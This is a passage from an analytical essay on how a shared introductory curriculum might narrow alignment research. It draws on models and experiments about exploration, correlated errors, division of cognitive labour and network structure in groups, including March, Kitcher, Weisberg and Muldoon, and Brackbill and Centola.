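In March's model, members of an organisation never learn from each other. Miller, Zhao and Calantone (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn from each other, placed them at different distances from each other, and included tacit knowledge, which people can pass on only in person. They describe their results as qualifying and extending March's. They found that contact with distant colleagues adds little if the code already carries knowledge between them. A written course could likewise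 replace some of the contact between research groups, but not the part that depends on working alongside someone.

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, removed the code. Members instead compared themselves with their contacts and tended to adopt the majority opinion of those who were doing better. The 100 questions came in blocks of five, and a block earned points only if all five answers were right. A newcomer answering at random would get a block right about once in 243 tries. Members belonged to small groups, and Fang and colleagues varied the share of links that ran between groups.

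Performance was highest when about 10 percent of links crossed between groups. When everyone was linked to everyone else, members quickly became alike and scored an average of 36.7 out of 100. When the groups had no contact, they stayed different but scored close to zero because good answers could not spread. In the version published in 2010, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, moderate linking kept its advantage when the problem's difficulty, the environment's stability and the turnover rate were varied.

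In March's model, the questions are independent of each other and the score is the number of correct answers, so correcting any answer always raises the score. The organisation gets stuck because right answers disappear from it. Some later papers describe the model as an NK landscape, although March's article contains nothing like one. For example, Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, write that March first identified such landscapes as a good way to represent group innovation. In an NK landscape, a solution has N parts and the value of each part depends on K others, so a group can get stuck at a solution that no single change would improve, even though a better one exists.

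Alignment probably has some of the dependence that March left out. For instance, monitoring a model's reasoning is more useful if other work keeps that reasoning honest. Fang and colleagues used blocks of five questions, which is closer to this situation, and they also found that it was harmful for everyone to become alike too quickly.

### The price of correlated errors

March's model explains how people come to share mistakes. A standard result in statistics gives the cost. Suppose n researchers each estimate how likely an approach is to work. Every estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two researchers have correlation r. The variance of the group's average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

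variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A group of 600 researchers, roughly the lower estimate of the technical workforce in 2025, is equivalent to about 86 independent people if the correlation is 0.01, and about 10 if it is 0.1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so recruiting more people with the same correlated errors soon stops helping. Doubling the field to 1,200 would raise the first figure only to 92 and leave the second at about 10.

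These values of r are illustrative. No known study has measured the correlation between alignment researchers' errors, or how much of it comes from courses. The formula also describes the accuracy of a pooled opinion, not the number of approaches people pursue.

### Common causes

Errors can be correlated even if the people who make them never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish opinions that influence each other from opinions that have a common cause. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes jurors see more good in a defendant, so their verdicts are correlated even though no juror has influenced another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the typical common causes, and a course supplies all of these. Someone who hears the same mistake from two graduates on different continents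 may therefore wrongly count it as two independent opinions.

Shared evidence can limit how much a group's accuracy improves with size. In Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, proved a version that allows voters' judgments to have common causes, such as shared evidence. Larger groups still do better than small ones, but their success rate levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

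Suppose a course's evidence is misleading on 20 percent of questions. Graduates are right 70 percent of the time when the evidence is good and 30 percent of the time when it misleads them. One graduate is then right 62 percent of the time, while the majority view of a large group approaches 80 percent accuracy but can't exceed it. If the course trained people to follow its evidence more closely, so that they were right 90 percent of the time when it was good and 10 percent when it was misleading, each graduate's accuracy would rise to 74 percent, but the group's limit would stay at 80. Replacing weak readings so that the evidence misled people on only 10 percent of questions would raise that limit to 90. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore think their theorem restores the importance of education, which would seem unnecessary if any large crowd were bound to be right.

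### Influence that does not shrink

People also keep talking after forming a first opinion. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who start with independent, imprecise estimates of some quantity and then repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. When the group reaches agreement, the shared opinion is a weighted average of the first estimates, and the weight on each person's estimate is called their influence.

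Golub and Jackson proved that the consensus of a growing society approaches the truth in exactly one case, when even the largest individual influence shrinks towards zero as more people join. If one person keeps a weight of 0.2 however many others join, a fifth of that person's original error will remain in the consensus. A small group that everyone pays attention to, like Bala and Goyal's royal family, can also prevent convergence to the truth.

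They also found that how fast a group reaches agreement is unrelated to whether it finds the truth. March's result looks different because his members replace their own opinion with the one in the code, while people who average opinions keep part of each. Which model better fits alignment research depends on whether newcomers combine the standard view with their own or replace their own with it.

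*Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the averaging model to groups in which some people, like many newcomers, start with no opinion. Even a network that would be wise by Golub and Jackson's standard may then use only a fraction of the available information, because an opinion gains weight from every uninformed person it reaches before other opinions do. An introductory course could gain weight this way, since it is well placed to reach newcomers before other sources do.

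### Whether anyone revises the course

A course resembles March's code only if its organisers revise it using what graduates discover. To see how much revision matters, suppose the first edition overestimates the promise of some approach by an amount e. Newcomers give the course's view a weight w and their own evidence a weight 1 − w. In a large cohort the errors in their evidence average out, so the cohort's average opinion is wrong by w × e.

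If nobody revises the course, every later cohort is wrong by the same amount, however many people take it. In Golub and Jackson's terms, the course is a participant whose influence never shrinks. But if the organisers base each new edition on the previous cohort's average opinion, the course's error falls from e to we, then w²e, and so on. After three revisions, 12.5 percent of the original error is left if w = 0.5, and 73 percent if w = 0.9. As in March's model, the more completely people adopt what the course teaches, the less its organisers can learn from them.

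This calculation assumes that every cohort brings new, independent evidence. If graduates only repeated what they learned, organisers could not use their views to correct the course. March makes the even stronger assumption that his organisation always knows which members are better informed than the code. Alignment organisers don't know the right answers to most of the questions that matter, so they might instead listen to graduates who have prestigious jobs or who agree with the existing syllabus. The course could then keep its errors even if they revised it often.

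March's model is too pessimistic in another respect. An answer that nobody holds is lost for good in a closed organisation, but researchers can run experiments and may rediscover an idea the course left out. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the model, experimentation by members greatly improved what the organisation learned, as long as they did not experiment too much. Low turnover also offset some of the harm from fast socialization.

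### When a good source is worth the lost independence

A good course makes people more accurate as well as more alike. Suppose that a course raises the correlation between the errors of 600 researchers from 0.01 to 0.1. By the formula above, their average opinion improves only if the variance of each person's error falls by a factor of more than 8.7, so the typical error must shrink by about two-thirds. In a group of five, the typical error needs to shrink by only about 14 percent. Small teams can therefore benefit from a course that makes the whole field's average opinion less accurate.

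However, a course can raise the correlation between people's errors and still make their average opinion more accurate. Each person's error has a shared part, with variance s, and a private part, with variance v. The correlation between two people's errors is s/(s + v), and the variance of the average opinion of n people is s + v/n. If s = 1 and v = 99, the correlation is 0.01. If a course reduces v to 9 and leaves s unchanged, the correlation rises to 0.1, but only because the private errors are smaller, and the variance of the average of 600 people falls slightly, from 1.165 to 1.015.

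The course does harm if it adds more to s than it removes from v/n. In a field of 600, one unit of new shared error cancels out the removal of 600 units of private error. Each graduate would still be far better off, so satisfied participants are poor evidence that a course is good for the field. But a course can also reduce s. People who never take one have read the same news stories and seen the same films about AI, so a syllabus that corrected a popular misconception would make participants' judgements more accurate and less correlated.

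The result is similar in the jury example. A majority of 601 fully independent people, each right only 52 percent of the time, is right about 84 percent of the time, which is better than the 80 percent ceiling for graduates of the course. If each person is right 51 percent of the time, the figure drops to 69 percent and the course is better. Full independence is unrealistic, though, and a modest correlation among people who had not taken the course would remove much of their advantage.

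Averages and majorities may also be the wrong measure for research, where one outstanding result can matter more than many decent ones. March also considered competitions in which only first place counts. Training that makes performance better on average but more uniform can lower the chance of winning, especially against many rivals. For example, if 100 researchers' results are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best will be about 2.5 on average. Training that raised the mean to 0.5 but cut the standard deviation to 0.7 would lower the best result to about 2.25.

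When the course in the jury example misleads its graduates, 30 percent of them still reach the correct conclusion. That is enough to keep the right approach going, unless they conform to the majority, as Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated researchers did, or can't get funding for it.

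## Models of how to divide researchers among approaches

An unpopular approach has too few researchers if one more person would add more to it than to a popular approach. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) uses this comparison to model how much diversity of practice a field should have.

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray crystallography gives each of them a better chance than guessing with toy models, so they all use it. But only the toy models would have worked, and the chemists never find the structure. Each of them chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if some had tried the method that seemed less likely to succeed.

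Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if it was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

However, scientists who only want to be right themselves have little reason to work on a theory they think is false. Whoever works on it has to do so for the sake of the group or for a reward.

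### The best split

Each approach in Kitcher's model has a return function, which gives the chance that the approach succeeds if n people work on it. One version is

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−n/s))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and s sets how many people the approach needs. With s people, the chance of success is about 63 percent of p. Each additional person raises the chance by less than the one before.

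Suppose that there are two approaches with the same s, that at most one of them can succeed, and that p₁ is larger than p₂. The best split is the one where moving a person either way would gain nothing, which gives

n₁ − n₂ = s × ln(p₁/p₂)

If the field has fewer people than this difference, everyone should work on the stronger approach. Above that size, it should divide newcomers equally between the two.

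The numbers below are illustrative. The stronger approach has p = 0.6 and the weaker one p = 0.3.

| s | Researchers | Best split | Chance with best split | Chance if all join the stronger approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 57 and 43 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 and 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 600 | 369 and 231 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

When s is 20, the stronger approach is close to its limit long before all 100 people have joined it, so many of them would be more useful on the weaker one. When s is 200, even the hundredth person adds more to the stronger approach than the first would add to the weaker one. Splitting the field is better only if it has more than about 14 people when s is 20, or about 139 when s is 200. A small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one approach, but it should spread out as it grows.

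Even if the weaker approach had a p of only 0.03, the best plan would still give it 20 of the 100 researchers if s were 20, although this would raise the total chance of success by only about one percentage point. If s were 200, the field would need about 600 researchers before it should assign any to the weaker approach.

These gains are large partly because at most one approach can succeed. If the two approaches could succeed independently, with the same values of s = 20 and p = 0.6 and 0.3, the best split would be about 63 to 37. The chance of at least one success would then be 0.68, only 8 percentage points higher than with everyone on the stronger approach.

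### Approaches that need a critical mass

An approach may achieve almost nothing until enough people work on it. Kitcher's second return function starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at p once M people have joined. For n up to M, it is

chance of success = p(3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³)

With 100 researchers and M = 30, both approaches can be fully staffed, so any split that puts at least 30 people on each gives the full chance of 0.9. If M is 120, neither approach can be fully staffed, even with all 100 researchers. Putting everyone on the stronger approach then gives a chance of 0.56, while a 57 to 43 split gives 0.37.

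Kitcher also considers two rival theories, one of them true. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each is true, with q₁ larger. If everyone works on the true theory, the field gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses u₁. If people divide and the true theory overcomes its problems, the field gains a smaller amount, u₂. The chance of that is p when both theories have enough researchers. Splitting is better if

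p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

For example, if u₁ is 1, u₂ is 0.5 and p is 0.8, the left side is 0.4, so the field should split if the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent but not if they are 80 and 20. With a deadline, splitting might produce an answer so late that u₂ is only 0.2. The left side then falls to 0.16, and the field should concentrate even at 60 and 40. The calculation optimistically assumes that a false theory never overcomes its problems.

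### Rewards for coming first

Competition for credit may help divide scientists among projects without a central planner. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little or nothing. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule benefits society because it spreads researchers efficiently over research programmes.

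In Kitcher's version, everyone wants a single prize, and if an approach succeeds, each person working on it is equally likely to win. With s = 20 and all 100 people on the stronger approach, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize, but the first to move to the weaker approach would have a 1.5 percent chance. People keep moving until the split is 72 to 28, when nobody would gain by switching. The field's chance of success is then 0.81, close to the planner's 0.83, although nobody was trying to help the field.

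Competition does much worse when an approach needs a critical mass. With M = 30 and everyone on the stronger approach, a single person who switched to the weaker one would have about a 0.1 percent chance of the prize instead of 0.6 percent. At least eight people would have to switch together to benefit, and then others would want to follow. Kitcher's remedy is laboratories whose directors can move their whole group. In alignment, a mentor who takes on several fellows at once could do something similar, and an unorthodox direction without such a mentor might never get past its first one or two people.

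The priority rule also works less well if credit goes to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider point out in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that news of a discovery spreads through personal contacts, so when two people make the same discovery, the better-connected one often gets the credit. They simulated 100 scientists who took this into account when choosing between two programmes. The group started at the best split, 70 to 30, and quickly moved away from it. In alignment, a newcomer with few contacts might likewise choose a project more for the chance of recognition than for what it could contribute.

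Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) later examined how the priority rule can leave one programme with far more researchers than it should have. Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the rule discourages people from checking earlier results, so the case for it depends on those results being reliable. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects in structural biology attract the most competitors, who then rush and do poorer work. Wu and O'Connor consider it a promising option for funders to coordinate research more directly.

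### Searching without knowing the odds

In Kitcher's model, scientists know each approach's chance of success. He defends this assumption as an idealisation of rough judgements, such as the feeling that too many people are working on something. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents a model in which scientists lack this knowledge. Its landscape is a grid of 10,201 squares, each standing for a detailed approach to one research topic. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. Most of the grid is flat, apart from two hills.

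Simulated scientists start on the flat ground and know only about squares that they or their neighbours on the grid have visited. Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching:

- Controls ignore other scientists and try to climb whenever they find higher ground.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and prefer those that someone has already visited, provided that they are higher than their own.
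- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if the ground gets lower.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, in 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95 percent of runs but took 6,075 rounds on average when they succeeded. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers found both in only 12 percent of runs. Many followers circled on their own trails or each other's and never reached a hill.

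Adding a few mavericks made followers more productive. On their own, 400 followers explored 17 percent of the squares on the hills. With 10 mavericks added, the group explored 28 percent, partly because the mavericks' trails led followers to new ground. A group of 400 mavericks explored 90 percent, so the simulations gave no reason to include followers. Weisberg and Muldoon still favoured a mixed community, arguing that mavericks cost more because they can't borrow other people's methods and equipment, but their model doesn't include these costs.

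Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the programs for two of the three strategies. Under the published rule, controls walk fairly straight across flat ground, but in the program they stood still 98 percent of the time. Alexander and colleagues also simulated scientists who wander at random until they reach a hill and then climb it. Ten of these needed 249 rounds on average to find both peaks, about 1/24 as many as the controls. Mavericks were still faster, but much of their apparent advantage came from comparison with controls that barely moved.

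Alexander and colleagues also found that a group in which everyone searches the same way can outperform a mixed one. On more rugged landscapes, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, and scientists may be unable to tell whether those circumstances apply to them.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the result that everyone should be a maverick to other modelling choices. In her model, explorers look for approaches unlike existing work, while extractors work close to what others have done. Mixed groups do best, as long as scientists can move some distance to a new project and know enough about what others are doing. A course that surveys the field well would help explorers see what to avoid and extractors see what to build on. But training people for only one kind of project would make it harder for them to move to another.

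In later models, too, the value of diversity depends on the problem. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that differences in how scientists learn help only when problems are hard enough. *Better than Best* studied a landscape with many peaks, where scientists can get stuck on a low one. Groups did better when members copied a solution that was merely better than their own than when they copied the best one they could see, because copying the best brought everyone to the same place before they had explored the landscape. A syllabus built around one outstanding research programme could have this effect, while one that shows several good programmes might avoid it.

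### Diverse teams and able teams

A related argument concerns whom to admit. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each problem solver starts from a solution and improves it until they get stuck. Members of a team take over from each other, so the team gets stuck only where every member would.

The theorem assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that nobody finds the best solution from every starting point, and that wherever one person gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the population can improve on it. It also assumes that one type of problem solver is better on average than all the others, and that the pool of candidates contains many copies of each type. Under these conditions, a large enough team chosen at random does better than a team of the same size made up of the best individuals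 from a much larger pool.

For example, suppose four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but gets stuck at 3. Bob can get from 3 to 4 but gets stuck at 1 and 2. If all starting points are equally likely, Ann averages 3.75 and Bob 2.75. A team of two people like Ann still gets stuck at 3, while Ann and Bob together always reach 4. When the pool is large, the top individuals are all like Ann, and adding more of them does not help.

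The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial once one corrects an error in its statement. Its assumptions make the members of the team of best individuals identical, and guarantee that a large random team includes everyone needed to solve the problem. Real selection is rarely that extreme. The best applicants to a fellowship differ from each other, and a random team of ten may lack the one person who could solve the problem.

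Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the best individuals were not identical. Problem solvers searched a ring of 2,000 solutions with random values, and ten solvers chosen at random did slightly better than the ten best. Thompson attributed this to the known usefulness of randomness in search, not to diversity.

In 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how random the landscape was. On a completely random one, someone who did well on one problem had no particular advantage on the next, so the "best" people were hardly experts. On smoother landscapes, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of the best individuals could beat random ones. For alignment, it therefore matters whether skill on today's models carries over to later ones. ARENA's selection for technical aptitude is easier to defend if it does, but otherwise ARENA may be choosing people who will all get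 stuck in the same place.

### Applying the models to alignment

Nobody knows the return functions of alignment approaches. Researchers disagree about whether agent foundations could succeed at all, and they have even less evidence about how many people it would need. But they can still compare how much each mistake would lower the field's chance of success. In the two-approach example with 100 researchers, suppose a planner thinks s is 200 and puts everyone on the stronger approach. If s is really 20, the field's chance is 0.60 instead of 0.83. If the planner splits the field 57 to 43 and s is really 200, its chance is 0.21 instead of 0.24. A planner who finds both values plausible should therefore split the field.

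This advice depends on an approach's early recruits being the most useful. If approaches need a critical mass of 120 people, splitting researchers among them does 19 percentage points worse. Supporters of a neglected approach would strengthen their case by showing what three or four people could achieve with it.

Courses also increase the number of researchers, which Kitcher's model holds fixed. Suppose a course enlarges the field from 100 to 600 people but sends everyone to the stronger approach. If s is 200, the chance of success rises from 0.24 to 0.57, and splitting the larger field would raise it further. If s is 20, the enlarged field has a 0.60 chance, but a well-divided field of 100 would have had 0.83. Whether growth makes up for narrowing depends on how quickly each approach runs out of useful work for more people.

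A course also influences which approaches people know about, whereas Kitcher's prize-seekers know all their options. With s = 20, if none of the 100 researchers had heard of the weaker approach, all of them would join the stronger one, and the chance of success would be 0.60. If just ten knew about the weaker approach, all ten would gain by choosing it, and the chance would rise to 0.71. Once 28 knew about it, the field would reach the same split as if everyone did. So a short mention in a syllabus could be valuable even if most readers ignore it.

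A course could do as much harm by dismissing an approach as by leaving it out. If the course taught that the weaker approach had a 3 percent chance of success at best, when the true figure was 30 percent, no prize-seeker would choose it. A planner who believed the same figure would still assign it 20 people as a hedge, and the field's true chance of success would be 78 percent.

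## Laboratory experiments on communication in groups

Simulated researchers copy and explore according to rules the modeller chose, and real people may behave differently. Several teams have therefore put people in small groups, given them a problem, and controlled whose work each person could see. Many of these problems have local optima, which are fairly good answers that no small change improves, so a group can get stuck on one.

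### Copying the best answer so far

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) report an early experiment in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*. Participants guessed numbers, received a score for each guess, and saw how their neighbours' guesses had scored. Members of a group drifted towards similar guesses even when another answer was equally good. Long-range links helped when the problem needed little exploration, but groups with mostly local links did better when it needed more.

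*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) provides the clearest evidence for sparse links. The experiment recruited 180 people trained in statistics and asked them to choose which variables to use to predict an outcome, such as a company's weekly sales. The 14 available variables allowed 16,384 possible models. Some variables helped only if another was also included, so each problem had between 9 and 16 local optima. In each of 15 one-minute rounds, participants could add or drop one variable, or copy a better model from someone whose work they could see.

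Each of the eight trials compared two groups that had the same problem and the same set of starting models. The groups had 10 members in seven trials and 20 in one. In one group, everyone was linked to everyone else, but the screen showed only the four best models. In the other, people were arranged in a ring and saw the models of their four nearest neighbours.

The ring groups finished with a better model than the fully connected groups in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, the same kind of group would win all eight trials less than 1 percent of the time. The ring groups also found the best possible model in four trials, while no fully connected group found it.

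The fully connected groups were ahead at first, with an average score 69 percent better after one round, because 64 percent of their members had immediately copied the best model available. But most members were then making small changes to the same model. People in the two kinds of group explored equally often, but the ring groups found 36 percent more distinct models because their members started from different ones.

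Members of a fully connected group all saw nearly the same four leading models, much as newcomers on a common course all read the same few successful papers. This makes the experiment more relevant to a reading list than most work on networks is. However, the task made it hard to recover from early agreement. The program reversed any change that made a model worse, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach something better. According to Brackbill and Centola's supplement, the eight trials also drew on only three data sets, and all four perfect results came from the same one.

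### Combining two lines of work

Sometimes a group needs two ideas that different people have developed separately. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, studied this situation with 144 students in 24 groups of six. Participants had 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 combinations possible at the start each unlocked a new ingredient and began a separate path of discoveries. After the third discovery on either path, a group could progress only by combining ingredients from both paths.

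In half of the groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials participants saw only their partner's work. After that, members took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

| Groups that made the third discovery | Fully connected (12 groups) | Three pairs (12 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 6 | 11 |
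| On path B | 4 | 8 |
| On both paths | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that completed both paths then combined them. The fully connected groups again did better early on, but on average they found their best remedy by trial 35 and then stopped improving. By then, remedies on their chosen path scored so much better than the first steps on the other path that nobody had a reason to switch.

Separation helped only when the pairs took different paths. In three of the five groups of pairs that failed, all three pairs had happened to choose the same path, so visitors had nothing new to share. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but after the visits everyone switched to the one with the higher score. A common curriculum could cause the same failure as in the first three groups by starting every research group on the same path, even if the groups talked little afterwards.

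Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required both paths, and a visitor could learn a new ingredient in seconds. They expect small isolated groups outside the laboratory to lose ideas more often and come up with new ones more slowly. An intermediate amount of contact is therefore probably best, as it was in Fang and colleagues' simulations.

### A search where connections helped

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, found the opposite. Groups of 16 people searched a map for its highest-scoring point, and each person saw where three neighbours had looked and how they had scored. Across eight networks, groups did better when information could reach everyone in fewer steps, even though the map had several peaks, which should have favoured slow communication.

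Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. On a map, people can move from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a low peak can escape with one lucky guess. In the remedy task, people must find the earlier ingredients on a path before they can reach the later ones. The data scientists faced a similar limit because they could usually change only one variable at a time. Early agreement therefore does more harm when a neglected alternative takes many steps to develop. Alignment research is probably closer to the remedy task, because someone who takes up a neglected approach may need years to learn how good it could become.

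Mason and Watts also compared networks that differed less than those in the other experiments. Everyone in every network had three neighbours, so even the best-connected group was far from one where everyone sees everything. Their result is good evidence that news should travel quickly across a group, but their experiment didn't test what happens when everyone looks at the same work.

The effect of a network may also depend on how people use what they see. In simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), sparse networks did better when people copied the best performer they could see, and dense networks did better when people copied the most common solution. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) finds that earlier results can also conflict because of what people communicate, since collaborating on a solution has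 different effects from copying one. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, the ring also reduced variety among the language models, but not among the data scientists.

### Contact with breaks

A group can also limit communication by having everyone share their work only some of the time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked people in groups of three to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities, a version of the travelling salesperson problem. Participants had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. Some saw the other two members' latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

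In a second set of trials, participants could also reload their own best route with one click.

| When members saw each other's routes | Different routes tried per group | Found a shortest route | Found it when they could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 21.4 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 27.5 | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 30.5 | 44.1% | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found a shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, and their average route was just as good. Groups with no contact found a shortest route about as often as those with occasional contact (44.1 versus 48.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance), but their average route was worse. So occasional contact let weaker members catch up while the breaks preserved the variety.

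Even the person with the best route benefited from contact after a break, because the others' routes were worse overall but contained correct stretches that the best route lacked. This happened less often with constant contact because the routes were more similar.

Breaks in contact no longer gave an advantage when participants had the option to reload. Participants went back to their own best route and tried 20 to 29 percent fewer different routes, so they had less to show each other when contact resumed. A researcher who works alone but always returns to a familiar method may likewise add little variety to the field.

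The groups with occasional contact worked alone for three rounds before they saw anyone else's route, and the pairs in the remedy task spent half the session apart. Newcomers in an introductory course instead see the field's best work before they have tried anything themselves. Neither experiment tested whether working apart is as useful after people have seen others' work.

### Estimates and shared errors

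In some experiments people estimate a quantity instead of searching for a solution, so the danger is correlated error. The effect of communication on such estimates follows from an identity:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers

Suppose the true answer is 40 and three people guess 30, 50 and 70. Their average squared error is 366.7 and the variance of their guesses is 266.7. The difference, 100, is the squared error of the group's average. If they talk and move to 45, 50 and 55, their average squared error falls to 116.7 and the variance to 16.7. The members are now much more accurate, but the group's average is still 50 and its squared error is still 100. If only the person furthest from the truth had moved, from 70 to 55, the average would have been 45 and its squared error 25. So communication improves the average when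 the people who are most wrong change their minds the most.

Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), in *The kind of group you want to belong to*, used equations of this sort to compare two networks. In one, everyone saw everyone's answers. The other was a small-world network, which has tight local clusters but short chains connecting any two people. In two experiments, the small-world groups were more accurate.

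Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Belief Revision Dynamics in a Group Context*, describe the small-world condition in detail. Thirty-eight students at Lund University, in groups of 7 to 13, answered ten questions such as what percentage of Sweden is farmland. They answered each question eight times, the first time alone and then with two to five other people's answers on the screen. Most often, participants didn't change their answer, and a rule that predicted no change fitted their behaviour better than any of five rules based on averages or medians. People may therefore keep their own views for longer than the members of Golub and Jackson's averaging model, at least on questions where they have no special reason to trust the others.

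Larger groups can gain from communication if no member is too influential. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared networks of 40 people with a control condition in which nobody saw anyone else's answers. When no member was more central than the rest, exchanging answers made the group's average more accurate, even though the answers became more alike. When one person was visible to everyone, the outcome depended largely on that person's estimate, as Golub and Jackson's theorem would suggest. Burton et al. (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, cite other estimation studies, some in which social influence made errors more correlated and some in which it raised accuracy.

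*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people in which a well-connected core helped groups solve problems when messages could travel both ways along each link, but not when they could travel only one way. A syllabus carries information only one way unless its organisers learn from graduates, so this result supports March's emphasis on a code that changes quickly.

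### From a half-hour task to a research field

Most of these groups had between 3 and 40 members, and the longest of the search tasks described in detail, the remedy game, took little more than half an hour. The fully connected groups led for about half of that game, but for much less of the data science competition. Nobody can convert these times into years of research, so the experiments can't show whether a field's deadline will fall within the early period, when copying helps.

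Participants in the search tasks also learned the exact score of every solution as soon as they tried it, except in the number-guessing task, where Mason and colleagues added random noise to the scores. With exact scores, participants who copied the leader were copying the best answer so far. Alignment researchers have no such score, and may copy whichever approach has had an encouraging early result or a famous supporter. Suppose that one approach is worth 60 points and another 50, but early results measure each with an independent, bell-shaped error whose standard deviation is 20 points. The worse approach will then look better about 36 percent of the time. A field that quickly agreed on the apparent leader would therefore often choose the wrong approach, a danger most of these experiments leave out. But unclear results would also make it harder for separated groups to recognise a good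 idea when they saw it, so sparse links could lose some of their advantage.

None of the experimenters varied what participants had learned beforehand. Brackbill and Centola gave both groups in each trial the same varied set of starting models so that only the network would differ. A common curriculum would make the starting points more alike. To test this, an experimenter could arrange every group in a ring and give some groups ten different starting models, others ten copies of one random model, and others ten copies of a good model that an expert had chosen. If the groups with the expert's model got stuck more often than the groups with ten different models, sparse links would not undo the effect of a shared start. If they did better, the quality of what people learn first would matter more than its variety.

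## Measured effects of instruction on later choices

The experiments on group links left open whether people search less widely after someone has shown them an approach. Psychologists have tested this with children, designers and writers, and economists have followed judges, managers and doctors to see whether training changes what they do at work. None of them studied an alignment course, which adults take voluntarily because they already care about the subject.

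### A toy with four functions

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. It squeaked when a child pulled one tube out of another, and had a hidden light, a musical pad and a mirror. An experimenter showed one group how to make the squeak and told them "This is how my toy works!" She gave a second group the same demonstration but broke off right after it, saying she had forgotten something. With a third group she pretended to find the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

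| What the child saw first | Kinds of action tried | Share of play time spent on the squeak | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Nothing | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had the full lesson also stopped playing sooner, but they had tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute.

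Bonawitz and colleagues think the children reasoned well. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, so a child can infer that there are none. Suppose a child thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a second function, and that a teacher would demonstrate it 90 percent of the time if it existed. After a lesson without it, Bayes' rule gives

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04

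The chance has fallen from 30 to 4 percent. If the teacher leaves early or doesn't know the toy, her silence isn't evidence and the chance stays at 30 percent.

A second experiment, with 64 children, supported this explanation. Children who overheard another child being taught found an average of 0.75 other functions, while those who overheard a parent being taught found 1.31. A child can assume that another child needs to hear the same things, but an adult may already know them. Bonawitz and colleagues could not rule out that the children also paid less attention when the pupil was their own parent.

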